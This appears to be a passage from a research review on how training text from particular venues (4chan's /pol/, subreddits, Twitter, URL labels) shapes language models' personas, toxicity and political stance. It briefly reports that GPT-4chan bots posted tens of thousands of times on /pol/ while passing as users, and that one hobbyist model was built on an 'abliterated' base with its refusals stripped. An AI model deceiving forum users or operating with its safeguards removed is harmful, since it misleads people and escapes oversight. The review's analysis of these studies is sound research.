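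The last two columns show the treatments' side effects. Loss measures how badly, on average, a model predicts the next word of ordinary web text, so lower is better. Weak steering raised it by only 0.03 in both models. Strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the 4chan model, so the probability the model gave the correct next word fell to a little over half its previous level, on a geometric average. A ToxiGen score of 2.6 is less impressive if the model has also become much worse at writing.

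The increase in loss also complicates the explanation. If 4chan text disentangles toxicity from other features, steering should raise the 4chan model's loss less than the clean model's. But strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 4chan model's by more than twice that. The same nominal strength may have a bigger effect in one model than in the other, so it's fairer to compare them at similar losses. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still clearly less toxic, scoring 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scored 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage disappears under heavier steering, where it scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, compared with the clean model's 13.3 at 2.88.

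Preference training gives cleaner evidence because it reduced toxicity far more in the 4chan model at almost the same loss. The example answers made little difference between the two, but they did erase the 4chan model's extra toxicity, lowering it from 49.5 to 37.6, slightly below the clean model. Someone who tested only the post-trained models could not have told from these scores that one of them had been trained on about two billion tokens of /pol/.

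Adding 4chan text reduced toxicity only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues don't present 10% as a general rule, and the best share could differ for a larger model trained on more data.

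Adding 4chan data hardly changed general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, scores went from 31.2% without 4chan data to 32.1% with 10% and 32.8% with 20%. Guessing would score 25%, so scores had little room to fall. The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. With only 200 prompts per model, that difference could easily be due to chance.

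### A persona for some contexts or for all of them?

The test can't show whether the untreated models absorbed 4chan's hostility as part of their default persona, because many of its prompts were themselves cues for that hostility. A hateful statement about a minority group is far more likely on /pol/ than on an average web page. A model that had only learned to recognise /pol/ would continue such a statement in the board's style, but might write a recipe without any hostility. Li and colleagues didn't report how toxic the models were when they wrote without a prompt or answered everyday questions.

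The effect of the instruction also suggests that the 4chan model's hostility depended on context. Asking for respectful text barely changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts (31.2 to 31.0) but nearly halved the 4chan model's. These were base models with no training in following instructions, so the request probably worked by making a polite document more likely. The 4chan model may have learned to distinguish hostile text from other text more sharply than the clean model did.

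The experiment also lacks a model trained on a different forum. Text from /pol/ is more toxic than C4, but it is also shorter, more conversational and fuller of slang, and any of these differences could have affected how well the treatments worked. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a similar control for a related question. Removing every toxic sentence from a small pretraining corpus, about 3.4% of all sentences, produced a less biased and slightly less capable model. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance just as much but didn't reduce bias as much, so the toxicity itself seems to have mattered. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for untreated models, but it doesn't show whether the more biased model would have been easier to correct.

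Jiang, Araújo and colleagues come closer to isolating 4chan's style. They had Gemini rewrite their messages from /pol/ to remove the toxicity, then trained a smaller Gemini model on the result. A larger Gemini model, used to detect machine-written replies, missed 4.2% of the small model's replies before the training and 31% afterwards. The small model may have picked up something of how people write on 4chan even with most of the abuse removed. But no copy was trained on rewritten posts from anywhere else, so the change could come from training on informal human conversation of any kind. The larger model also judged only whether replies looked human, not whether they resembled 4chan posts.

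### Disagreement, irony and group identity

Li and colleagues measured only toxicity, not how often the models disagreed, whether they were being ironic, or whether they wrote as members of a group. 4chan users are usually stereotyped as contrarian as well as abusive, but a toxicity score doesn't show whether a model is contrarian. For example, "You're right, they're all idiots" is toxic but agreeable.

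No published experiment seems to have measured any of these after training a model on an anonymous board. The closest evidence on disagreement comes from Reddit, where most people post under lasting pseudonyms. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads and added replies from DialoGPT, which Microsoft had trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Crowd workers then labelled each comment as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral towards the earlier ones.

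People agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment tend not to reply to it. Both models learned this pattern and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Across all the comments, there was only about one disagreement for every four agreements. The labels are somewhat unreliable, since the workers' judgements of agreement and disagreement matched only modestly better than chance would predict. Still, these models would have looked hostile to an outsider while mostly going along with whoever they were talking to.

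A 4chan user who rejects everything in the newspapers may agree with nearly everything on /pol/, which complicates the idea that a model trained on the board learns a contrarian persona. The model could learn that user's opinions and contradict mainstream claims, or it could learn a habit of contradicting people and also object to claims popular on /pol/. An experimenter could distinguish the two by comparing how often the model and a copy trained on another forum disagree with each kind of claim.

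In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) measured group identity in language models. They had models complete thousands of sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They then trained models from three families on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats and repeated the test.

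| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a positive sentence, "We are" relative to "They are" | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Odds of a negative sentence, "They are" relative to "We are" | 1.8 | 6.5 |

Favoritism towards "us" and hostility towards "them" both grew, and the hostility grew more. After training on Republican tweets, for example, the smallest GPT-2 model completed one sentence as "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." Hu and colleagues also removed the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the tweets and retrained this GPT-2 model on what remained. Its biases were then about the same as the original model's or lower, so the removed sentences probably caused most of the increase.

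Unlike the ToxiGen prompts, "We are" doesn't indicate where a text comes from, so the test comes closer to measuring the model's default persona. But a model whose latest training was entirely on tweets will tend to write tweets whatever the prompt, so the result doesn't show how it would describe "us" in a news report. The tweets were also selected for partisanship, so they don't represent Twitter as a whole well, let alone 4chan.

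The same test would be easy to run on a model trained on /pol/. If the social identity account is right and anonymity makes people write as members of a group, the model should distinguish sharply between "us" and "them". If anonymity merely lowers people's inhibitions, the model might be rude about both. Irony would be much harder to measure, because even readers of 4chan often can't tell whether a poster means what they say.

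### GPT-4chan and its successors

Hobbyists have trained several models heavily on 4chan. These models are weak evidence because their developers wanted them to sound like 4chan and mostly didn't set up controls. But the models do show what happens when the share of 4chan text is much higher than in Li and colleagues' mixtures.

GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released in June 2022, was the first model trained on 4chan to become well known. He trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter base model, on the same three and a half years of /pol/ posts that Li and colleagues later used. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, bots running the model then wrote over 30,000 posts on the board within a few days. Users eventually identified them as bots, largely because they posted so often.

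Kilcher said in his video about the project that the model captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism and trolling, along with a "deep distrust of any information whatsoever". This is the most direct description available of learned contrarianism, but it is only the impression of the model's maker. The bots also posted only in /pol/ threads, where every earlier post was a cue to write in the board's style.

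On the model's documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, ykilcher reported that the model did significantly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. According to Fortune (2022), he said in the video that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" makes a model more truthful, though he acknowledged that the test's shortcomings might explain the result.

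The design of TruthfulQA probably explains why GPT-4chan scored higher on it than GPT-J, the model it was built from. The benchmark uses questions that many people get wrong, so a model that has learned popular misconceptions can do worse than guessing. In one multiple-choice version, GPT-4chan chose the true answer 22.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing (22.6%), while GPT-J scored lower. The Gradient argued that the extra training had made GPT-J forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, and that training it on random strings of characters would have raised its score even more. GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers, but the test counts an irrelevant answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could do quite well by changing the subject to insult someone.

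Yotsuba, a later model built on the same idea, had the opposite result. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* describes continued pretraining of Qwen2.5 7B on more than two million threads from a cleaned version of the same collection. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.33 to 48.54. The developers suggest that conspiracy theories and satire in the training data made the model worse at choosing facts.

However, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell even further, by 8.52 points, and conspiracy theories are an unlikely cause of that. Twelve of its fourteen scores got worse. Part of the reason may be that many posts on /pol/ respond to images. The developers kept those threads but trained on text alone, so the model learned from conversations about images that were missing from its training data. Brach and colleagues also found that TruthfulQA scores fell after training on Reddit and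 on posts by AI agents, so this model's drop on that test may have nothing to do with 4chan.

The two results may not conflict, since general forgetting could produce both. GPT-J started below chance and rose towards it, while Qwen started with much better answers and got worse. The developers also seem to have scored the test differently, and neither trained a comparison model on another forum. The only evidence about Yotsuba's persona is frzr-labs' statement that the model consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang and formatting.

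All these models learned from /pol/, just one of 4chan's boards. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by another hobbyist, v2ray, describes two models, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on posts from other boards, mostly from 2023. v2ray chose the data partly for its "coherent replies and nice topics", although people don't usually describe 4chan that way. Comparing v2ray's models with Yotsuba could help separate 4chan's general habits from the politics of one board, although the base models differ. The release includes no test results.

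The boldest claims concern Assistant_Pepe, a series of assistants by a developer called SicariusSicariiStuff. In *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026), the developer says the aim was to increase helpfulness and "shitposting" (deliberately silly or provocative posting) while reducing positivity. The model has 70 billion parameters and is based on Meta's Llama 3.1. It beat Meta's own two assistants of the same size on a public leaderboard's measure of intelligence, apparently scoring 35.25 against 31.37 for the better of the two. The developer sees this as evidence that 4chan data improves models.

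The data included 4chan posts, but the developer doesn't say how many, and no version was trained on the same data without them. The negativity was also added deliberately, so it doesn't show what a model picks up from 4chan alone. The developer also cites two trick questions that the model answered correctly, one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. A 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data never got both right.

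Another problem is that the developer built the smallest version from an "abliterated" model, one already modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests, according to the hosting company Featherless' listing, *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026). Some of this version's lack of restraint therefore came before any training on 4chan.

Despite these flaws, the series' developer makes a claim about default personas that the developers of the other 4chan models don't. In *Assistant_Pepe_32B*, the developer says the model needs no opening instructions to behave this way because the persona is "baked into the weights". That is plausible, since post-training can give an assistant almost any manner its developer chooses. The same page describes how hard it was to remove the underlying Qwen model's dry, rigid manner. Xing and colleagues' Qwen models also changed far less than Llama after training on popular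 posts, so how much of a platform's persona a model takes on may depend a good deal on the model.

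## Models trained on single Reddit and Twitter communities

A model trained on /pol/ could learn the habits of 4chan users in general, or only those of the people who argue about politics there. Reddit makes it easier to tell the two apart because its communities, called subreddits, share software and a voting system, but each has its own subject, rules and regulars. If models change in the same way whichever subreddit they are trained on, Reddit's general norms may be responsible, but if the changes differ by subreddit, the communities probably matter.

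### One label for each community

Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, collected about 16 million comments from 112 subreddits related to well-being in cities. They kept users who had written at least ten comments across two or more subreddits, which left 301,429 people, and sorted them into communities in five ways:

- by the subreddit where they were most active
- by which subreddits they shared with other users
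- by how similar their posts were in content
- by a mix of shared subreddits and similar posts
- by who replied to whom.

For each way of grouping people, they took the ten largest communities and trained an *adapter*, a small set of numbers added to a model whose own numbers stay fixed. The model was IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite 4.1. Each training example began with an instruction naming the community, followed by a Reddit post and some of the comments, and the model learned to produce the reply that a member of the community had actually written.

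The experiment trained one adapter on all ten communities and always included the community label, so it can test whether a persona appears after a venue cue but not whether that persona becomes the model's default.

Ghaffari and colleagues also tested Granite without extra training, and an adapter trained on all the communities pooled. The pooled adapter is the most useful comparison because it shows how much a model learns from Reddit in general.

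| Version | Perplexity | Sentiment gap | Topic gap | Community score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.0 | 0.302 | 0.065 | – |
| All communities pooled | 45.1 | 0.090 | 0.043 | – |
| Grouped by subreddit | 38.3 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.262 |
| Grouped by shared subreddits | 40.6 | 0.078 | 0.055 | 0.239 |
| Grouped by similar posts | 49.0 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.132 |
| Grouped by both | 42.6 | 0.113 | 0.058 | 0.224 |
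| Grouped by replies | 43.5 | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.167 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real comments. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 40 equally likely tokens. The two gaps measure how much generated replies differ from real ones in sentiment and topic. Lower is better for the first three measures.

Training on Reddit made the model's sentiment much more realistic, but the pooled adapter achieved about 90% of the subreddit adapter's improvement, and two of the five groupings did worse than the pooled adapter. Most of what the model learned about tone therefore had little to do with any particular community. It may not have had much to do with Reddit either. Granite had probably already been trained as an assistant, since the researchers used its chat format, and training it on any informal human writing might have made its tone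 more realistic. No adapter was trained on another platform, so we can't tell.

Naming the subreddit seems to have helped more with predicting words, since the pooled adapter achieved only about 65% of the improvement in perplexity. Even this comparison is rough, because the way people are grouped determines which ten communities are largest, so the adapters were apparently tested on different comments.

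### Vocabulary, topic or opinion?

The community score is meant to show whether the adapters learned to write differently for each community. Ghaffari and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of the ten communities a generated reply was written for. It scored 0.262 for the subreddit adapter, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing. But the classifier used only the frequency of distinctive words, so its score could reflect differences in topic, such as bicycles in one community and rent in another.

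Even that may not be due to the adapter, because each reply responded to a real thread from the community. Any competent model will mention bicycles when replying to a thread about bicycles, even if it has learned nothing about the people who post there. Running the classifier on the starting model's replies to the same threads would have tested this, but the paper treats the community score as undefined for that model.

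This might also explain why the score was higher when the groups matched subreddit boundaries more closely. Ghaffari and colleagues take the pattern as confirmation that subreddit identity shapes how the adapters write. But threads in one subreddit tend to share a subject, while people who write similar posts may be scattered across Reddit. Grouping people by similar posts gave a score of only 0.132, which would be odd if the adapter had learned how each group writes.

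The experiment didn't measure stance. A tenant and a landlord use much the same words about rent, so the classifier and the topic measure might not distinguish them. The sentiment measure also relies on a dictionary of positive and negative words. So the gains in *RedditPersona* don't clearly go beyond vocabulary, topic and a general Reddit tone.

In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) did measure attitudes, but they prompted existing models rather than training new ones. They collected 9,947 popular comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 from 207 subreddits, which they chose partly because users of different subreddits had reacted to the same articles. They then asked two of Google's Gemini models to comment on each article and used GPT-5 to label the attitude and tone of the real and generated comments.

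When the prompt asked for a Reddit-style comment without naming a subreddit, Gemini 2.5 Pro exaggerated Redditors' sarcasm. Its comments were sarcastic 37% of the time, compared with 22% for real commenters. Naming the subreddit reduced the figure to 30%. Adding the subreddit's description of itself and asking the model to reason about the community before writing reduced it to 22%.

However, the sarcasm was often misplaced. The share of comments whose tone matched a real reaction to the same article fell from 36% when the prompt named no subreddit to 31% with the fullest prompt. Naming only the subreddit improved the match in 79 subreddits and worsened it in 85. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better, improving in 95 and worsening in 75. A model can evidently reproduce a community's average tone without predicting what its members will be sarcastic about.

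### Separate models for separate groups

Earlier researchers often trained a separate model for each group, which gives the group's views a better chance of becoming the model's default. For *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats, identifying each side by the politicians people followed. They had both copies complete phrases such as "Dr. Fauci is the" for 30 public figures and groups, generating 1,000 completions for each.

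A sentiment classifier scored the completions, and the researchers predicted that the party whose model produced more positive ones would also be more favourable in a national survey. These predictions were right 97% of the time, averaged over five runs, compared with 70% for always guessing "Democrats". The prompts didn't mention a party, so the models' learned opinions appeared without a partisan cue.

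But the models had memorized much of this. About two-thirds of the completions for the best prompt also appeared in the training tweets. Simply searching the tweets for people's surnames and scoring the sentiment of the matching tweets gave the right answer in 28 of the 30 cases (93%).

Another result from the same paper is more relevant to ordinary pretraining, which mixes text from many groups. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues trained a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and started its prompts with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". This model was right between 38% and 53% of the time, compared with at least 72% for the original GPT-2. The researchers suggest that the opposing sentiments cancelled each other out. Alternatively, the prompt may have been a poor cue, since people rarely announce their party this way in a tweet.

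Chu, He and colleagues (2024) applied a similar approach to Llama 3, a much newer and larger model than GPT-2, in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities*. They used retweets to find six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image, and trained a separate copy of the model on up to 10,000 tweets from each.

The researchers asked the trained copies of Llama for tweets on 27 subjects that rarely appeared in the training tweets, and discarded any tweet that closely resembled a real one. A classifier trained on real tweets scored 0.53 at recognising the intended community, compared with 0.40 when the tweets came from a Llama without this training but with 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. An expert on eating disorders also judged the trained copies' tweets the better match for the community in 248 of 300 comparisons.

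The best evidence that these models learned more than vocabulary is their answers to a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, which didn't require them to write tweets. The copy trained on a community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0 for concern about weight and body shape, while the copy trained on opponents of eating disorders and diet culture scored 13.3. All six copies were trained on tweets in the same format, so Twitter's general norms can't explain the difference.

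However, the questionnaire asks about the same subject these communities discuss. A model trained on posts by thousands of people who wish to be thinner may give the corresponding answers without becoming, say, more anxious about money. Chu and colleagues also don't report Llama's questionnaire score before this training, so we don't know which communities changed its answers.

### Political side against platform

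Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, compared the effects of platforms and subgroups more directly. They assembled left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist collections of text from both news and Reddit, six in all and similar in size. The Reddit text they labelled "centrist" came from subreddits that aren't about politics. They then continued pretraining copies of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on each collection.

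Researchers measured the models' political lean with 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online test. For each statement, RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement". Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved its score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), but most other shifts were small.

The paper gives an average change on social issues of 1.60 for Reddit and 0.64 for news. These averages are hard to interpret as measures of influence because shifts in opposite directions presumably cancel out. Left-leaning Reddit text alone produced a shift of 6.00, so the average over the three Reddit collections would be at least 2.00 if every shift counted as positive. If shifts do cancel out, the other two Reddit collections together made RoBERTa slightly more conservative, and there is no sign of a political lean common to all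 of Reddit.

Feng and colleagues also trained the politically altered copies of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. Copies trained on left-leaning text were about two percentage points more accurate than those trained on right-leaning text, while choosing Reddit or news text changed accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. On this task, at least, the text's political leaning mattered more than its platform. The differences were smaller and less consistent on two hate speech detection tests.

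Part of the platform's effect may come from topic. Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit changed the models' social views more because people there argue more about social issues, while the news covers more economics.

### Demographic groups and Bluesky clusters

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) tried to represent demographic groups instead of political ones. They trained eleven adapters for Llama 2 on popular answers from 13 subreddits, such as AskAGerman and AskWomen, where only members of a group are supposed to answer. The prompt named the subreddit. The answers differed in plausible ways. For example, the "German" adapter recommended German television channels. But when asked about gun laws, the "women" adapter replied as an Australian.

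Haller and colleagues warn that Reddit adds a "global layer of bias" to every answer, because the model's "Germans" are only Germans who post on one subreddit. The warning is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't measure how large this bias is. They mostly judged the answers by reading them, and they report no scores for Llama 2 without fine-tuning or for an adapter trained on all 13 subreddits together. *RedditPersona* improves on this considerably by including both kinds of baseline.

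Data from another platform could help show what is specific to Reddit. In *BluePrint*, Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025) collected posts from Bluesky, a site similar to X, during a single month before Canada's 2025 election. They grouped 236,331 users by the content of their posts and trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. When people saw a model's post next to a real one, they identified the better version's posts 56% of the time, compared with 72% for the best model without this training. Training hardly improved predictions of whether users would like, follow or repost.

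These results don't show whether Bluesky has a different persona from Reddit, because the two projects used different models, topics and measures, and most of the Bluesky groups are defined by interests such as sport or Canadian politics. Some of the users may not be people. In an example from the guessing game, the "human" post is a football score alert that looks automated.

### When differences between authors look like differences between venues

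The people in all these experiments chose their own communities, so the results can't separate a community's norms from the sort of people it attracts. Suppose anxious people write negative posts 40% of the time and calm people 10% of the time, whichever site they use. If 20% of LinkedIn's users and 60% of X's users are anxious, then 16% of LinkedIn posts and 28% of X posts would be negative. A model trained on X would get much more negative text than one trained on LinkedIn, even though nobody had changed their behaviour to suit either site.

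*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' Big Five traits. A classifier predicted from the text whether a writer was high or low on a trait, with 93.8% accuracy. The researchers also trained copies of Llama 3 to write like people with high or low scores. The classifier recognised the intended trait in 80% of these models' posts, compared with 59% when GPT-4o-mini was only given a description of the trait. Differences between writers on one platform can therefore produce models with different personas.

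The 93.8% figure is suspiciously high. *FACET* could barely predict people's self-reported neuroticism even from whole interviews. One possible explanation is that another program estimated the Facebook trait scores from the users' writing, so the classifier was partly learning to copy that program. Even then, the problem for experiments on venues would remain, because a model learns from the traits a text displays.

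Researchers can make the problem worse by cleaning their data. Haller and colleagues removed comments by people who had posted in several related subreddits, such as both AskALiberal and AskConservatives. This gave them cleaner groups, but the removed comments could have shown how the same person's writing changes between communities.

### Separating venue, author and topic

A better experiment would start with people who discuss the same things in more than one place. For example, researchers could find people who have discussed new bike lanes both in their city's subreddit and in a cycling subreddit. They could then train copies of one model on collections that differ in only one respect:

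| What differs between two copies' training text | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | Authors and topics | Effect of the venue |
| Authors | Subreddit and topics | Effect of who posts there |
| Topics | Subreddit and authors | Effect of what people discuss |

As controls, one copy of the model would learn from all the subreddits pooled and another from ordinary web text. All the collections should have the same number of tokens and posts of similar length, since short posts alone changed the models that Xing and colleagues trained. Several copies of the model would need to train on each collection, each with a different random seed.

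Most of the data needed for this already exists. Everyone in the *RedditPersona* data posted in at least two subreddits, and Wen and colleagues have shown how to find news articles that several subreddits discussed. Extending the design to different platforms would be harder. For example, the developers Treves and colleagues studied had written fewer than 1,000 LinkedIn posts in total, far too few to train a model on.

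The test prompts should not hint at a platform or community, and should mostly concern subjects absent from the training text, such as a recipe or a dispute with a neighbour. He, Chu and colleagues (2024) provide a useful example in *Community-Cross-Instruct*. They put the same questions to models trained on rival subreddits, excluded some topics entirely from training, and tested with and without the subreddit's name. However, GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the answer key, so their method is better suited to studying a community's opinions than its way of writing.

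Researchers need to score style and stance separately. To measure style, they could classify the answers before and after another model paraphrases them, which would show whether a difference depends on slang and formatting. To measure stance, they could ask the model about each claim and its opposite, such as "the city needs more bike lanes" and "the city has enough bike lanes". A model that has absorbed cyclists' opinions should accept the first and reject the second, while a model that has become contrarian should object to both.

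This design would still miss part of a venue's influence. People who post in several places may be unusually good at adapting to each one, or unusually unwilling to adapt. Holding the topic constant also removes a real effect, because a community's norms determine what people bring up as well as how they word it. For example, few people would announce a divorce on LinkedIn.

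## Web addresses and live posts as cues that switch a model's voice

The adapters in *RedditPersona* learned from replies that were each preceded by a community's name. Developers can similarly put a source label before each text during pretraining. The model then doesn't have to infer the venue from the words, and a user can later request a venue by typing its label. Changing only the label while keeping the same model is also a clean test of whether a persona appears on cue.

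### Control codes

CTRL, an early model of this kind, had 1.63 billion parameters. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and started every sequence with a *control code* for its source, such as Wikipedia, a collection of books, product reviews or one of 45 subreddits. In the mixture formula, the code identifies the venue *v* that the text comes from.

Given the code for relationship advice and the words "My neighbor is", CTRL continued with "a jerk and I don't know what to do". Given the code for legal advice and the same words, it continued with "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool". The code changed both the subject and the tone of the text, as moving from one subreddit to another also does.

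For one large collection of web pages, CTRL was trained with each page's full address as the code. It learned enough about how addresses work to respond to invented ones. It wrote a news story about a bright object in the sky for a CNN address ending in "star-spotted", but a story about the actress Winona Ryder when the same ending appeared on the site of a celebrity news programme.

Keskar and colleagues also used the model with Bayes' rule to rank the sources a sentence might have come from, treating all sources as equally likely beforehand. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were the subreddits for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Removing the full stop was enough to drop the conspiracy subreddit from the top three and put one for simple explanations first.

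These examples show that a code can switch the voice, but Keskar and colleagues didn't measure how often or how strongly it did so. We also can't learn anything about default personas from CTRL, because it always needs a code.

### Removing the labels before training ends

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo, a method for training a model that works with or without a web address before the text. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. Only the document counted towards the loss, so the model learned to use the address but not to predict it. For the last 10%, they trained on documents without addresses. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web pages.

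The last phase, training without addresses, was essential. A model that saw addresses throughout pretraining averaged only 50.3% on ten tests when the prompt had no address, while an ordinary model averaged 55.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary model. The MeCo model, which went through the last phase, averaged 56.7% on the ten tests, slightly better than the ordinary one. So a model can learn a skill from labelled text but partly fail to use it when the label is missing, and a fairly short period of unlabelled training fixes this. The same could be true of a tone of voice, though Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

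Developers have started to use labels in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose training texts began with a readable note listing their content type, language, domain and source.

### A 4chan address and a trivia address

Gao and colleagues then put different addresses before test questions, without giving the model any worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

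| Address before the question | Easy science | Hard science | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised the CommonsenseQA score by 6.2 points, while the 4chan address lowered it by only 1.1 points. With 1,000 questions from each test, a 1.1-point drop is about 11 questions, which could easily be chance. But the 4chan address lowered all four scores, so it probably did a little harm overall.

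We can't conclude that the model was playing a poorly informed 4chan user, because it may have had little idea of what 4chan is like. Its training pages had been through a quality filter, and 4chan isn't among the fifty most common sources. Even Wikipedia, the most common, supplied only 0.256% of the documents. These tests also measure knowledge, and a rude person can still know everyday facts.

The trivia address may have worked mainly by making the model more likely to treat the text as a quiz. Five worked examples, which also mark the text as a quiz, raised the MeCo model's CommonsenseQA score from 54.7% to 63.8%, a larger gain than the address produced. With those examples in place, addresses that Gao and colleagues had invented to suit each test raised the MeCo model's average over the ten tests by only 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1. On CommonsenseQA alone, though, the ordinary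 model gained 1.3 points and the MeCo model 1.4, so an address can sometimes help a model that wasn't trained with labels.

The toxicity experiment comes closer to testing persona. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 texts with no prompt and scored them with Detoxify, a program that detects abusive language. Putting en.wikipedia.org first lowered the average toxicity in both models, and training with labels strengthened the effect. The model trained without labels had presumably learned what a Wikipedia address means from links and addresses in web pages.

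Gao and colleagues didn't report testing whether a 4chan address makes the texts more toxic, so we can't tell whether addresses evoke unpleasant personas as readily as polite ones. Part of the drop in toxicity with a Wikipedia address could also come from topic, since an article about a Belgian railway station is unlikely to contain insults.

### Turning up a venue's voice

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, went further by exaggerating the effect of a label. They had the model score each possible next word twice, once with the label and once without, and combined the two:

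score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 the result is the same as just using the label. Raising γ further strengthens the label's effect. For example, if a word scores 2 without the label and 3 with it, its score at γ = 4 is 6, which makes the model much more likely to choose it.

They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, adding labels to 90% of them. When they used this method with the address of The New York Times, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a numbered list beginning with "Big" and "Beautiful". With the address of a medical news site, it continued with "150 years of medical excellence". With Reddit's address, it became chattier, wrote "What if I told you" and ended up advertising Reddit. They gave another model, trained with topic and format labels, the label for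 a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At γ = 2, it wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 because he "wore too much jewelry".

The persona a model adopts for a website can thus be faint, realistic or a caricature, depending on the strength of the cue. This may be relevant to Gemini's excessive sarcasm when Wen and colleagues asked it for Reddit-style comments, because a direct request for a style is a very strong cue. But the Paris and Caesar texts are single examples from small models, and pages chosen for their educational value are an odd source for learning how people write on Reddit.

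Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement on ordinary tests. Their version of MeCo averaged 46.7% with five worked examples, the same as their ordinary model. Mixing labelled and unlabelled pages throughout training raised the average to 47.8%, but the gain almost disappeared without worked examples (46.9% against 46.7%). Their data and test suite differed from MeCo's, which may explain the discrepancy.

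### What a model learns from a scrambled address

An address could help a model in two ways. Its words could indicate the kind of page, as "wikipedia" and "physicsforums" do, or it could just show that certain documents belong together. Gao and colleagues separated these possibilities by replacing each site's address with a random string, the same one for every page on that site. The label no longer identified a page as coming from Wikipedia, but the model could still learn that pages with the same label had something in common.

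The scrambled addresses worked as well as the real ones, and both averaged 56.7%. Topics written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, and keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from grouping similar documents. The differences are small, though, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. They repeated the last 10% of the ordinary model's training three times, and its average varied by about 0.1 points, but repeating all of pretraining would probably produce more variation.

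Labels have to be fairly specific to help. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), labels that sorted pages into three levels of quality didn't help, while scores on a scale at least ten times finer let a model match an ordinary one with 40% less training text. Similarly, fixed topic categories made no difference, but specific topic descriptions helped. By analogy, a label that identifies a particular forum should be more useful than the generic label "forum".

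The result with scrambled addresses suggests that a model doesn't need a site's name or reputation to learn how people write there. It could learn the habits of /pol/ from posts marked "7dsj" and reproduce them whenever that string appeared. But Gao and colleagues tested the scrambled labels only on knowledge and reasoning, and didn't check whether they could switch the model's tone.

### When labels make a model worse at recognising a source

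If a label always supplies the source, training does less to teach a model to infer it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages so that they knew the source of every sequence.

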